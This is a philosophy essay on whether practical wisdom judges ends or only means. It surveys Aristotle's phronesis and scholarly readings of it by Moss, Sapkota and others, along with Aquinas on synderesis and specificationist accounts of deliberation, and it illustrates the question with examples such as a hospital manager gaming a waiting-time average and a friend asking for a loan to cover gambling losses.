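# Does wisdom judge ends, or only the means to them?

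## Ends, means and what it is to judge an end

Practical wisdom is excellence in judging how to act and how to live. Philosophers since Aristotle, who called it *phronesis*, have disagreed about whether it includes judging goals. On one view, a wise person assesses goals themselves and can tell that some are not worth having. On a rival view, a wise person only works out how to reach goals already fixed by something else, such as upbringing, character or desire. The dispute affects whether someone who pursues a pointless or terrible goal with great skill and foresight could be called wise.

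Ordinary descriptions of wisdom tend to include judging both ends and means. The philosopher Robert Nozick's long list of what a wise person needs to know, reproduced in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), starts with the most important goals and values of life, followed by how to reach them without giving up too much. The online essay *Notes on Wisdom* describes practical wisdom as, in part, reasoning well about how to pursue goals. It adds in brackets that this includes which goals are worth pursuing, the question that raises most of the philosophical difficulties.

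### Ends and means

An end, or goal, is whatever someone is trying to do or bring about. Schmidtz (2008), in *Choosing Ends*, defines ends as things people do pursue, as opposed to things they ought to pursue. The first definition is the useful one here because, under the second, every end would be good by definition. Not everything a person values is an end. Schmidtz values his car all the time, but it becomes something to pursue only if the parking brake fails on a hill.

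A means is whatever helps to bring about an end. Some means are causes, such as flicking a switch to light a room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) also includes preconditions, such as registering for a conference in order to attend it, and precautions, such as getting vaccinated to prevent a disease that might interrupt the school year. It also includes what philosophers call constitutive means, which are parts of the end rather than causes of it, such as playing one measure of a sonata in order to play the sonata. A means does not have to guarantee the end, as long as it has some chance of helping.

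A final end is one that a person pursues for its own sake and not only for something further. Schmidtz gives the example of a two-mile run. If he wants to run simply to be out running, the run is a final end. If he runs in order to be healthy, it is a causal means. If he wants some aerobic exercise, the run is itself the exercise, not a cause of it. One run can be more than one of these at the same time. "Final" therefore describes how a person holds an end, and even a minor end can be final. Aristotle's highest good has to meet a stricter standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aristotle's Ethics*, it is desirable for itself, it is not desirable for the sake of any other good, and all other goods are desirable for its sake. A person can therefore have many final ends without having a highest good in this sense.

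Deliberation is reasoning aimed at deciding what to do. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024), in *Practical Reason*, report a disagreement about whether such reasoning concludes in a belief about what one ought to do, an intention, or the action itself. More important here, people can respond to reasons without deliberating. In Wallace and Kiesewetter's example, fear is fitting when there is danger and unfitting when there is none, yet people do not normally reason their way into it. Judging an end, which means assessing whether it is worth pursuing, may sometimes work the same way. A man halfway through an angry letter might just see that the feud is not worth carrying on. Seeing it this way may be unreliable, but a definition of judging should not rule it out in advance.

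### Specifying, weighing, taking up, giving up

To specify an end is to make it definite enough to act on. Someone who wants to get some exercise, for example, has to pick a form of it. Schmidtz compares the run with a stationary bicycle by asking which is easier on his knees, which takes less time and whether the noise will bother the neighbours. Hills (2008), in *Why Prefer a System of Desires?*, quotes the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of someone who wants entertainment and has to decide what would make for an entertaining evening. Neither person asks whether exercise or entertainment is worth wanting.

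We weigh ends when they compete for the same time or money. Williams mentions doing one thing after the other or, if that is impossible, considering which matters more. Hills wants to do his homework and also to play Scrabble. The homework matters more, but he may still want to play, so an end can be outweighed without his giving it up. Giving it up would not always be better, either. A man with five dollars and two charities at his door can fully support only one, but he would not be a better man if he stopped caring about the other.

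Weighing does assess an end, but only by the standard of the person's other ends. Wallace and Kiesewetter describe how one might criticise a desire for leisure because it frustrates professional success, which the person cares about more. Someone whose ends were all terrible could still do this kind of weighing without making a mistake.

Taking up an end means acquiring a new one. Schmidtz's example is Kate, a teenager who wants a career but has none in mind. She settles on surgery and comes to pursue it for its own sake. Schmidtz separates her reasons for choosing the end from her reasons for pursuing it afterwards. She may have chosen surgery because she needed to settle on something, and still operate years later because she loves the work.

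Giving up an end is different from achieving it. Kate's teenage goal of settling on a career disappears because she has reached it. But someone may abandon a goal without reaching it, after discovering that the desire behind it rested on a false belief or finding the means too burdensome. Wallace and Kiesewetter note that, on one widely discussed reading of the rule that people should take the necessary means to their ends, a person can comply either by taking the means or by dropping the end. A person can therefore drop an end for the sake of consistency alone, without judging its worth. Schmidtz adds that people need no reason to have ends that nobody chose, such as survival, but do need a reason to reject them.

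None of these four operations is the same as judging an end. People take up goals by imitation and drop them out of boredom, with no view about their worth. They also judge a goal worthless and keep pursuing it. So showing that people can reason about how to specify their ends does not show that they can reason about whether those ends are worth having. The distinctions are not perfectly sharp, though. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* defends a method of specifying an end so that it fits best with all one's other ends, and then extends the method to ultimate ends. If that works, specifying an end already involves a good deal of weighing and perhaps some judging.

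### The hospital manager

Suppose a hospital manager is told to cut the average wait. Of every hundred patients, eighty are simple cases who wait 1 hour each, and twenty are complex cases who wait 6 hours each, so the average wait is (80 × 1 + 20 × 6) ÷ 100 = 2 hours. Separate staff treat the two groups, so removing the complex cases would not shorten the wait for the simple ones. If the manager turns the complex cases away, the average falls to 1 hour, but no patient sees a doctor any sooner and twenty do not see one at all.

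If the manager reasons only about means to the stated end, turning people away is an excellent plan. It is quick, nearly free and certain to bring the number down, while hiring doctors costs money and takes months. The manager might still reject the plan because of other ends, such as keeping the job, obeying the law or looking after the sick, but without those ends there would be no objection to it.

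Specification does better, because it requires settling whose waits count towards the average and when a wait stops. On the natural reading, the average covers everyone who comes for treatment, from arrival until a doctor treats them, so the twenty still count after the manager sends them elsewhere. If each of them is treated at another hospital after 12 hours in all, the average over the hundred is (80 + 240) ÷ 100 = 3.2 hours, and the trick has made things worse by the manager's own measure.

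That reading doesn't cover every case. Suppose the manager moves staff from complex cases to simple ones, so that simple cases wait half an hour and complex cases wait 7 hours. The average is now (40 + 140) ÷ 100 = 1.8 hours. The sum includes every patient and nobody has cheated, but the people with the hardest conditions wait longer than before. To object to this, the manager has to judge the end and ask whether a lower average is worth having if these patients wait longer. An hour may matter little to someone with a sprained wrist and a great deal to someone with a failing heart, but an average gives both hours the same weight. The manager might decide that the right end was always to prevent anyone from coming to harm by waiting.

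Real hospitals face milder versions of this. In a worked example in HSJ, a British journal for health managers, a hospital that favours small operations cuts its waiting list from 27 patients to 24 in a week, but the patient who has waited longest may never have surgery if small cases keep arriving. BMJ Group's *Activity focused on meeting minimum requirement, after which it tails off* covers research on an 18-week waiting target in Britain's National Health Service. The researchers suggest that hospital trusts may choose patients by the target instead of by clinical need, since it gives them no incentive to treat people who have just joined the list or have already passed 18 weeks. They did not design the study to uncover managers' motives. Some may never have questioned the target, and others may have thought it foolish and met it anyway.

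If the low average was only a means to patients' health, then calling it a poor target is criticising a means. Instrumentalists, who agree with David Hume's followers that reason can assess means but not final ends in themselves, can accept that criticism. People disagree about a different case, in which a manager wants the low figure for its own sake, much as a collector wants a complete set, and has no other end that it frustrates. They disagree about whether anyone could show by reasoning that this manager is making a mistake.

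The *Instrumental Rationality* entry gives a starker case of the same kind, in which a madman's strongest desire is to set off a nuclear war and he knows which button will do it. If he intends to press the button, his attitudes are perfectly coherent. Theories that derive reasons from desires imply that he ought to intend this, while theories that derive reasons from independent value presumably imply that he ought not to. Both kinds of theory agree that his attitudes are coherent, so coherence cannot settle the disagreement.

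### Having good ends, understanding them, reasoning to them

Now take a second manager, who refuses to turn the twenty patients away. Suppose that she is wise. Three different claims might lie behind that description:

1. She has good ends.
2. She understands why they are good.
3. She reached that understanding by reasoning.

She could have good ends but little understanding. Perhaps the people who brought her up looked after the sick as a matter of course, and she can only explain that one does not send ill people home. Or she may have accepted her ends on somebody's word. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wisdom, some philosophers think that knowing how to live from others' testimony is not enough, partly because wise people must be able to advise others. This is a decent argument for requiring understanding, but it does not show that the understanding must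 come from reasoning, because a person can give good reasons for her ends when asked without having reached her ends through them.

A person can plausibly also know what is good and fail to pursue it. The philosopher Dennis Whitcomb imagines a deeply depressed man who knows how to live well but has no ambition except to stay in his room. Whitcomb would take the man's advice and call him wise. Opponents answer that a man who does not really care may know a lot but is not wise. The example supports the possibility of such knowledge whether or not the man counts as wise.

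Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, argues that a wise person must know what is good or important for well-being, including how much various goods matter relative to each other. But in most of his examples, people acquire this knowledge through things that happen to them. Someone dreads losing a job, loses it, struggles through, and realises that losing friends, health or integrity would have been far worse. A parent expects a long drive with three children to be bearable and finds that it isn't. These people revise their view of what things are worth without deliberating. So one can consistently hold that the wise must have good ends, and even that they must understand them, while denying that they must have reasoned their way to that understanding.

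A defender of the reasoning requirement can reply, using material from Grimm, that people draw bad lessons from experience too, like the man who concludes from a painful break-up that he should never trust anyone again. The wise person has to tell the good lessons from the bad, and one could call that reasoning. This reply has some force, but it stretches "reasoning" to cover nearly any intelligent response to what happens, which makes the claim that the wise reason about ends much less controversial than it first sounded.

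### Whether reason can judge ends, and whether the wise must

Whether reason can assess final ends is a different question from whether a wise person must assess them. It is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to the other.

Even if reason can show that some final ends are mistaken, the second manager, who was well brought up and has seldom examined her goals, may not fall short of wisdom. Wisdom does not require many of the things reason can do, and examining one's ends may be one of them.

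A philosopher can also ground norms in sentiment and still hold that wisdom judges ends. Valerie Tiberius, who works in Hume's tradition, does both. The APA Committee on the Status of Women describes her work as grounding norms in sentiment and not in pure principles of reason. Her account of wisdom, which Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Reflective Life* examines, covers the grounds for committing to a value, revising it or abandoning it. Her wise person asks whether her values fit together and whether she finds it rewarding to live by them. A critic may object that a well-organised set of bad values could pass this test, but that objection is to the standard Tiberius uses, not to the claim that she expects the wise to examine their ends.

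An answer about reason settles the question about wisdom if we add a premise, such as that wisdom is only skill in reasoning. Then, if reason cannot assess final ends, the wise cannot be required to assess them. That premise needs its own defence, and Aristotle might not accept it. He wrote that we do not deliberate about ends, but he also held that nobody can be practically wise without being good. Both can be true if the wise person's ends become right in some way other than by deliberation.

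## Aristotle on what sets the goal

Aristotle's remark that we do not deliberate about ends comes from a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics* about how doctors, orators and statesmen think (III.3, 1112b11–27; numbers like these give the page, column and line of the standard Greek edition). A doctor takes health as given and deliberates about how to bring it about, not about whether to heal. He works backwards from that goal until he reaches something he can do at once, and if there are several ways, he picks the easiest and best. If a step is impossible, such as one that needs money nobody can provide, he gives up.

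A doctor who treats health as her goal without question at the bedside may once have spent a year deciding whether to go into medicine. Sapkota (2016), in *Aristotle on Practical Wisdom and the End of Action*, suggests that Aristotle may only mean that nothing can work as an end while we are still deliberating about it. Someone torn between two careers has neither of them as a goal yet. Once she settles on one, she can deliberate about how to pursue it. On this reading, III.3 describes the role an end plays in deliberation but doesn't explain where the end came from.

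A passage in Aristotle's other main work on ethics, the *Eudemian Ethics*, is harder to read this way (1227b23–25). He asks outright whether virtue makes the goal right or the things toward the goal. He answers that virtue makes the goal right, because there is no reasoning about the goal and we must lay it down as a starting point.

By virtue he means virtue of character, such as courage, temperance or generosity. People acquire it by habituation, that is, by repeatedly doing brave or generous things, ideally from childhood, until they enjoy them. Aristotle places these virtues in a part of the soul that does not reason but can listen to reason (I.13). Practical wisdom belongs to the part that does reason. So if virtue of character sets the goal, reason apparently does not.

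### The passages in Books VI and VII

In VI.5 Aristotle describes the practically wise person as someone who deliberates well about what is good for himself, with a view to living well as a whole and not only to health or strength (1140a25–28). The Greek says only that he deliberates about what sorts of things are "toward" living well. This might seem to include asking what living well consists in, but Pires de Oliveira (2017), in *Nicomachean Ethics VI.9*, agrees with the scholar Thomas Tuozzo that the same phrase, applied to health in the same sentence, clearly means the steps that lead to health. It would be odd if the phrase meant something different when applied to living well.

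The dispute centres on Aristotle's statement in VI.12 that "virtue makes the goal right, practical wisdom the things toward it" (1144a7–9). He adds that only a good person can see what is best, because vice distorts our view of the starting points of action (1144a31–36). In VI.13 he says that nobody can be good in the strict sense without practical wisdom, or have practical wisdom without virtue of character (1144b30–32), and that no decision is right without both (1145a4–6).

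In VII.8 Aristotle compares the ends of action with the hypotheses of mathematics. Both are starting points, and we do not learn either by reasoning. We learn the ends of action through virtue, whether natural or acquired by habit (1151a15–19).

Read literally, most of these sentences mean that character supplies the end. Pires de Oliveira seems right that Aristotle nowhere says as plainly that practical wisdom supplies it. He comes closest in the last sentence of VI.9, but its grammar is ambiguous.

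### The pronoun in VI.9

In VI.9, Aristotle asks what it is to deliberate well. Efficiency is not enough, because a clever bad person can calculate correctly and get himself a great evil (1142b18–20). Nor is it enough to reach the right result by the wrong means or too late. Aristotle concludes that if wise people deliberate well, good deliberation is correctness about what promotes the end, "of which" practical wisdom is a true supposition (1142b31–33). Here, to have a supposition is to take something to be so.

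Aristotle calls practical wisdom a true supposition, but the Greek pronoun *hou*, which indicates what it is a supposition of, could refer to the end or to what promotes the end. A public-domain English version, *Book 6*, keeps the ambiguity with "what conduces to the goal of which prudence is the true apprehension". Pierre Aubenque, John Burnet and L. H. G. Greenwood all took practical wisdom to be a true view of what promotes the end. Their reading fits III.3 well, although it makes Aristotle repeat himself. Anthony Kenny, Nancy Sherman and the French commentators Gauthier and Jolif took it to be a true view of the end itself, and inferred that practical wisdom supplies the end.

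Pires de Oliveira grants that this second reading seems more natural at first. But the inference doesn't follow from it. A ship's navigator has a true belief about the destination because the owner told her where to go. A wise person likewise has to know the end to deliberate towards it, whatever set that end. C. D. C. Reeve wrote in 1992 that practical wisdom grasps the truth about ends, but that natural or habituated virtue enables it to do so.

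Some intellectualists, who think that practical wisdom, or reason more broadly, helps determine the end, do not rely on the clause. Hämäläinen, in *Aristotle on the Cognition of Value*, argues that we need reason to tell good ends from bad ones, but he takes the pronoun to refer to what promotes the end and bases his argument on other passages. The clause is probably weaker evidence than some commentators have taken it to be.

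### Moss's case for character

The fullest recent defence of the non-intellectualist reading is Jessica Moss's, in *Virtue Makes the Goal Right* (2011), and in a book of 2012, *Aristotle on the Apparent Good*. Julius Walter and Eduard Zeller held a version of the view in the nineteenth century, but Hämäläinen knows of no recent interpreter who held it before her. Her argument goes roughly as follows:

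1. Aristotle says repeatedly that virtue makes the goal right, and that we do not deliberate or reason about the goal. We should take him at his word unless something forces us not to.
2. Virtue of character is the excellence of the non-rational part of the soul, and it comes from habituation, which is itself non-rational.
3. Reasoning needs starting points that it does not produce. In theoretical inquiry, intellect (*nous*) grasps them. In action the goal is the starting point, and virtue teaches it. So character does for action what intellect does for theory.
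4. Character therefore supplies the goal itself. It doesn't just keep us loyal to a goal that we got from somewhere else. Practical intellect works out the rest.

Moss explains how habit could give someone a view of what is good. On this account, a person who has often acted generously, and enjoyed it, forms a general picture of such activity as good. She forms it through *phantasia*, usually translated "imagination", which Aristotle also ascribes to animals. Intellect then turns the picture into a thought that she can use in deliberation, but adds nothing to its content. Sapkota quotes Moss's line that "Character supplies the content of the goal".

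Practical intellect is left to work out much more than instrumental means. Suppose a woman brought up to be generous has a neighbour with a leaking roof. She works out that she will need a ladder, which is an instrumental means. She also works out that the generous thing to do is to spend Saturday on the roof with him, because he would be ashamed to take money. This second conclusion settles what generosity consists of in this case, and Moss counts it too as working out the "things toward the end". Angioni (2009), in *As relações entre “fins” e “meios” e a relevância moral da phronesis*, had already identified specifying a vague end as the main work of practical wisdom. On Moss's reading, the woman had her goal all along and her wisdom lay in seeing what it required, though in ordinary speech we might say that she had chosen a goal for Saturday.

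On Moss's reading, Aristotle thinks that some goals are good and others are not, and that a badly brought-up person is wrong about which are which. So the wise person does judge ends, in the sense of having a correct view of their worth, but gets that view from having learned to enjoy the right things.

### The case for giving reason a share

Many scholars have found it hard to accept that character alone is responsible for ends. Pires de Oliveira (2017), in *Virtude do Caráter e Phronesis na Ethica Nicomachea*, collects some of their reactions. John Cooper and W. F. R. Hardie thought the idea misleading, and Sarah Broadie thought it absurd on a first reading. H. H. Joachim treated Aristotle's statement of it as a slip. These reactions mostly express disbelief, but there are also arguments.

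Terence Irwin argues that deliberation is broad enough to reach happiness itself. When we deliberate about what promotes happiness, we discover what it consists of, and so form a more precise conception of it. Moss can accept nearly all of this. Finding the constituents of happiness is one way of working out the things toward the end, and she already assigns that work to practical intellect. But she would deny that the person acquires a new end by doing it. It isn't obvious how much this difference matters. If I want to live well and conclude after much thought that living well includes friendship, reasoning has led me to pursue friendship for its own sake, whether or not anyone calls it a new end.

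Richard Sorabji relies on a passage in VI.5 where Aristotle says that temperance preserves practical wisdom, because pleasure and pain can corrupt our view of what to aim at (1140b11–20). On Sorabji's reading, practical wisdom provides the true view of the end and temperance protects it. Moss has a decent reply in VII.8, where Aristotle says that virtue teaches the right opinion about the starting point, which is more than protecting it. But Aristotle also says there that virtue preserves the starting point and vice destroys it, so the passage offers some support for both readings.

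Hendrik Lorenz argues that virtue of character is itself partly rational. Aristotle defines it as a state concerned with decision, and in VI.13 he says that it involves right reason and does not merely conform to it. Lorenz adds that if generosity were wholly non-rational, the thought a generous person puts into helping someone would not strictly be an exercise of generosity. If he is right, intellectualists can agree that virtue sets the goal, because reason would be part of virtue. Pires de Oliveira replies for the other side that Aristotle has already explained in I.13 the peculiar sense in which character is rational: it listens to reason, somewhat as a child listens to a father. Virtue could then involve reason without including any reasoning. It is less clear that this is all Aristotle means in VI.13, where he seems to require more than obedience.

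Hämäläinen argues that in III.3 Aristotle rules out only deliberating about ends, which leaves other ways to use reason. We might discern that an end is good in something like the way we see that a line is straight. He cites VI.11, where Aristotle says that *nous*, and not *logos*, grasps both the first principles and the last things (1143a35–b1). So when Aristotle writes in VII.8 that *logos* does not teach us the starting points, he may be excluding only inference. Moss answers that discernment need not be rational, since Aristotle says that perception discerns things, and animals have perception. Hämäläinen objects that any animal can discern a source of pleasure, whereas Aristotle says that finding the right course is not easy and not for everyone. But this may only mean that few people have had a good enough upbringing.

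The analogy with theory has a weakness of its own. *Practical Nous in the Nicomachean Ethics* argues that theoretical *nous* is a form of expertise that allows people to understand principles as principles and derive other truths from them, and that practical reasoning has a matching *nous*. If so, practical *nous* is a demanding intellectual state, and it is hard to see how childhood training alone could produce it. Moss could answer that even in theory, experts do not get the content of first principles from pure thought, though they may understand those principles better than anyone else. In the *Posterior Analytics* (II.19), Aristotle traces our grasp of first principles back to perception, memory and experience.

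### Sapkota's objections

One of Sapkota's three objections to Moss concerns the context of the famous sentence in VI.12. Aristotle opens the chapter with a puzzle about whether practical wisdom is any use to someone who is already good, since a healthy person does not need to know medicine. On Sapkota's reading, Aristotle replies by granting for the moment that a person could have virtue, and so the right goal, without practical wisdom. Even that person would need wisdom for the things toward the goal. In VI.13 Aristotle denies that anyone could be fully good without wisdom. So the sentence describes what wisdom would add if a person could have virtue without it, and is no reason to think that anyone can.

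This weakens one of the texts Moss relies on. But the same division of labour also appears at 1145a4–6, after Aristotle has dropped the supposition, in VII.8, and in the *Eudemian Ethics*. Sapkota suggests that the line at 1145a could mean that virtue *is* the end, because Greek can leave out the verb "to be", but does not base any argument on this reading. Sapkota also concedes that two things can each be necessary for being good while having separate roles. The objection does not affect the *Eudemian* passage, where Aristotle asks the question directly and gives a reason for his answer.

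Another objection comes from the function argument of Book I, where Aristotle argues that the human good is the excellent activity of the part of the soul that has reason. If a non-rational part sets our goals, Sapkota says, then having good goals is no part of human excellence, and a person who pursued bad goals brilliantly would be an excellent human being. Aristotle rejects that. Moss can point out that he counts the part that listens to reason as having reason in a sense (1098a3–5), so well-trained desires belong to human excellence too.

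Sapkota answers with a dilemma. Either the non-rational part grasps the goal without listening to reason, in which case reason does not explain why the goal is correct, or it grasps the goal by listening, in which case practical intellect has helped to set it. Sapkota considers a way out, which is that the reason it listens to could be somebody else's. Parents and lawmakers may have thought hard about what is worth pursuing, and a child can absorb their conclusions without repeating the thinking. Sapkota accepts this for a learner but not for a fully virtuous adult, and gives the example of someone raised as a vegetarian who collects animal skins, having never seen that the reason for not eating meat also counts against the collecting.

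The vegetarian is a good example, but I.7 doesn't make it a refutation. Moss can say that the vegetarian has a sound general goal but fails to see what it requires, which on Moss's account is a failure of practical intellect. She can also say that practical wisdom requires a good goal, even though it does not supply one, so reasoning brilliantly toward a bad goal is not wisdom. But she cannot easily say that the vegetarian understands the goal. If a fully virtuous person must understand why her goals are good, Moss has to allow for that understanding without letting it change what the goals are.

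The remaining objection concerns the incontinent person, who knows what he should do but gives in to passion. Sapkota's example is Victor, who is having an affair with his neighbour's wife and is ashamed of it. Aristotle ranks the incontinent person above the self-indulgent one because he still has the first principle (1151a20–25), which in action is the end. So Victor has the right goal but lacks virtue, which means virtue can't be what makes a goal right.

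Moss might reply that one non-rational part of Victor is in good order and sees the goal, while another part is unruly and gets in the way. Sapkota objects that if virtue includes whatever a person needs to act on the goal, it will include practical wisdom as well. Moss might instead say that Victor grasps only part of the goal, since he wants to act well in general but has lost the particular goal of leaving his neighbour's wife alone. Sapkota answers that the starting point habituation provides is then only part of the goal, and that Moss still has to show that habituation could provide the rest. Even a man who believes he is doing right by regularly beating his children has the general goal.

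The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Moss can agree that habituation does not provide the particular goals, because she counts them among the things toward the end and assigns them to practical intellect. Sapkota admits in a note that the two have similar views of what habituation supplies but differ over what to call the end. For Sapkota an end is something concrete, such as taking leave to look after one's mother, whereas for Moss it is something general, such as acting well.

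Victor is also a problem for the intellectualists. Aristotle says that nobody can be both practically wise and incontinent (1152a6–8), so Victor, who is incontinent, has the right end without practical wisdom as well as without virtue. If his case shows that virtue does not set the end, it shows the same about practical wisdom. It is more natural to conclude that people can have a good end in a weaker or a stronger way, and that the virtuous and wise have it in the stronger way. That would also explain how Aristotle can say that only the good see what is best and still allow that Victor retains it.

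### How anyone learns that contemplation is best

Book X raises a different problem for Moss. Aristotle argues there that the happiest life is one of contemplation, the exercise of theoretical understanding for its own sake (X.7). It is unclear how a wise person could learn this by habituation. A child can do just acts before becoming just, and come to enjoy them, but nobody can contemplate in this way before understanding anything. A child who recites a proof without following it gets none of the pleasure of following it. The taste for contemplation seems to come through teaching, and so through the intellect.

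Moss accepts that intellect supplies the ultimate end for people who take up the contemplative life, but argues that it does so by building on what character has already provided. On her account, a well-brought-up person already sees excellent activity as good, and makes that goal more specific on discovering an activity that is more excellent than the rest.

This is a real concession, though, and the reply only partly makes up for it. In X.7 Aristotle argues that contemplation is best because it exercises the best thing in us, we can keep it up longer than other activities, and it depends least on other people. Someone persuaded by these arguments may also come to see the rest of her life differently. She may think, as Aristotle does, that we work to have leisure and fight wars to have peace (1177b4–6), so the point of much practical activity is to make room for something else. It seems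 strained to say that reason has contributed nothing to the content of her goal. But the faculty responsible need not be practical wisdom, because the insight that contemplation is best might belong to theoretical intellect.

Character still has an important role. Aristotle says that students need good habits before they can learn anything from lectures on ethics (1095b4–6), and that arguments do not move most people to be good (X.9). A person who had only ever enjoyed food and applause might follow every step of the argument in X.7 without changing how they live.

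### Whether VI.12 is about choosing or doing

All of this assumes that when Aristotle says virtue "makes the goal right", he is explaining how we come to have the right goal. *Reason in Action in Aristotle* challenges that assumption by reading all of VI.12 as an answer to its opening puzzle about why practical wisdom is worth having oneself. If practical wisdom only helped us find the right means, we could rely on an adviser who had it, and Aristotle's sentence would not help answer the puzzle. To "make right" could instead mean to commit oneself to something, or to carry it out well.

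The paper also denies that the sentence gives virtue and practical wisdom exclusive tasks. We might say that one region of the brain regulates fear and another regulates hunger without implying that they work independently. Thirteen lines later, Aristotle uses the same construction to say that virtue makes the *decision* right (1144a20). But a decision results from deliberation, and he says in VI.13 that it cannot be right without practical wisdom. If the construction meant "virtue and nothing else", he would be contradicting himself. Moss cannot easily dismiss this argument, and it means that the sentence at 1144a7–9 cannot show on its own that practical wisdom has no part in the goal.

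On this account, wisdom adds a way of acting. A person can do what a just person would do without acting justly, as someone who doesn't know Spanish can copy its sounds perfectly without speaking it. The paper's main example is a woman who decides to offer money to her proud, unemployed brother. The decision leaves nearly everything else open, including what to say and when. After a few minutes at his house, she sees that it would be better to take him out to lunch first. Her grasp of why helping him is a fine thing to do guides her both as she deliberates and as she acts. An adviser could have told her to offer the money but could not have given her that grasp.

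The paper concludes that it is a mistake to ask whether Aristotle was a "Humean", or instrumentalist. Hume and his opponents both assume that reason directly affects only mental states, such as beliefs and desires, and affects the world through them. They disagree about whether reason can produce desires for new ends. Aristotle rejects the shared assumption. For him, a clockmaker's skilled repair of a watch is itself an exercise of reason, just as mathematical thinking is.

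This is a good reason to be careful with the label, but we can still ask whether the sister cares about generosity because of her upbringing or because she thought about it. The paper's answer is that virtue and reason specify her aims together. *Commentary on Pearson* defends a related view, the "Combo" interpretation, on which reason ultimately specifies some goals, desire specifies others, and sometimes both do. Moss could accept everything about the lunch and count it among the things toward the end.

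### Aquinas and natural reason

Thomas Aquinas, writing in the thirteenth century, agreed that practical wisdom, which the Latin tradition calls prudence, does not set the ends of the moral virtues, but he did not think character sets them either. In the *Summa Theologiae* (II-II, q. 47, a. 6), he says that natural reason does, through what he calls synderesis, every human being's standing grasp of the first principles of action.

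Like Moss, he compares practical matters with theoretical ones. In theoretical matters, we know some things naturally and draw conclusions from them. In practical matters, we naturally know the ends of the moral virtues, and the things that promote those ends correspond to the conclusions. Prudence deals with these conclusions, so it does not set the end. The moral virtues tend towards the end, but they do not set it either.

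So reason may still judge ends even if practical wisdom does not. Aquinas's prudent person relies on a rational judgment about ends that comes from neither deliberation nor prudence. But this judgment is very general. In the next article, Aquinas says that everyone knows by natural reason to act in accordance with reason, and that we use prudence to work out how to do so in a particular case. Prudence therefore has about as large a role for Aquinas as practical intellect has for Moss.

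Aquinas also has to explain how people go wrong about ends if everyone has synderesis, since Aristotle says vice corrupts the starting points themselves. He answers that nobody loses the most general principles, but passion can stop a person from applying them, and bad customs can wipe out the more specific principles that follow from them (I-II, q. 94, a. 6). He takes an example from Julius Caesar, who reported that the ancient Germans saw nothing wrong with theft (a. 4).

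## Specification: working out what a vague end requires

Aquinas thought that everyone knows to act in accordance with reason, but someone who knows only this still doesn't know what to do. Ends such as living well or being a good parent are vague in the same way. People need some idea of what living well or good parenting would consist of in their own circumstances before they can look for the means to it. Several philosophers since the 1960s have argued that working this out is reasoning about ends, although it is often mistaken for reasoning about means.

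Millgram's *Specificationism* (2008) gives the example of Aramis, a transport system in which French government bodies and their contractors invested about half a billion francs in the 1970s and 1980s. A passenger would sit down, punch in a destination and ride there without changes or stops. Someone who spends hours in traffic might want it built at once, but Millgram points out that this description is too vague to build from. No supplier could use it to bid on a part. The engineers first had to design the system, which meant deciding exactly what they wanted to build.

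Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, treats specification as an alternative both to finding means and to deducing an answer from a rule. Deduction would need rules without exceptions, such as "never break a promise". People usually start from looser ends and norms, which they can make more exact as cases come up.

### Kolnai and Wiggins

The title of Kolnai's *Deliberation is of Ends* (1962) contradicts Aristotle. Kolnai's examples include buying an encyclopaedia, visiting a friend, relieving a headache and protecting one's stomach. The last two can easily conflict. Suppose someone has a headache and the only tablets in the house upset her stomach. Whether the tablets will stop the headache is a question of fact, which she can settle by reading the leaflet. But she has to deliberate about whether the relief is worth the stomach ache, and both relief and a settled stomach are ends. *The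 Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to both Kolnai and Bernard Williams the view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, working out what will bring an end about is theoretical reasoning.

Kolnai's claim is more modest than it sounds, because he distinguishes ends from the "themes" or "interests" behind them. Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, points out that Kolnai's ends therefore serve further ends and could equally be called means. A person may deliberate about buying the encyclopaedia without questioning the interest in learning that makes it attractive. The headache case is also closer to weighing two ends than to specifying one.

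Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, discusses specification more directly. He takes Aristotle's phrase "toward the end" to cover constitutive means as well as causal ones. His examples of ends include a satisfying profession and an interesting holiday. Someone who wants a satisfying profession may have plenty of means, such as money for training, and still not know which profession would satisfy her.

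Wiggins concludes that finding and specifying the end is partly an intellectual problem and belongs to practical wisdom. He cites the clause in VI.9 with the ambiguous pronoun, but the clause is weak evidence on its own. His argument about choice is better. Aristotle says that choices reveal character better than actions do, which would be odd if everyone had the same end and chose only the means to it. The claim makes sense if a self-indulgent man's choices reveal his mistaken idea of living well.

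Cammack disagrees with him about bad people. On her reading of Aristotle, they want the same things as everyone else, such as health, honour and friendship. They start to go wrong by taking pleasant shortcuts, and eventually they are hardly capable of acting well. But it can be hard to tell choosing a bad means from misunderstanding the end. A man who tries to get friends by flattery has chosen a bad means to friendship, and has arguably also misunderstood what friendship is.

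### Russell's three steps and a request for money

Russell (2014), in *Phronesis and the Virtues*, divides Aristotelian decision-making into three steps. A person starts with an indeterminate end, makes it specific to the case at hand, and then works out effective means to that specific end. Moss also assigns the middle step to practical intellect, but she counts it as working out the things toward the end.

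Suppose Ruth wants to be a good friend to Owen. Owen has lost £2,000 betting on football and has not told his wife. He asks Ruth to lend him another £2,000 so that he can win it back. She can afford it, and she has no doubt that she wants to be a good friend, but this doesn't yet tell her whether to send the money. She could make the end definite in at least four ways:

| Being a good friend means | What Ruth might do | She succeeds if |
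|---|---|---|
| Giving Owen what he asks for | Send the £2,000 | He gets the money |
| Staying close to him | Lend the money, or pretend she hasn't got it | He still likes and trusts her |
| Keeping him from harm | Refuse, and perhaps phone his wife | He stops losing money |
| Helping him honestly and openly | Refuse, explain why, and offer to go through his debts with him | She is honest with him and offers help he could use, even if he turns it down |

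The same events can count as success by one standard and failure by another. Suppose Ruth refuses, explains why and offers to help, and Owen storms out, borrows from a colleague and loses that money too. She has failed by the first three standards, but by the fourth she has done what she set out to do, though she would have preferred a better result. If instead she lends him the money and he happens to win, she succeeds by the first two standards. It is too early to judge by the third, because he has his money back but may be more likely to bet again.

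Which version of the end she chooses also changes what counts as a means. A convincing lie about her savings is an efficient way to stay close to Owen, but it cannot be part of helping him honestly.

Suppose Ruth settles on the fourth version. She can now look for means, such as a free evening, Owen's bank statements and the number of a debt adviser. Looking for means may send her back a step. Owen might agree to go through his debts only if she helps him hide them from his wife, and Ruth would then have to reconsider what helping him openly involves. She may repeat the second and third steps several times before she acts.

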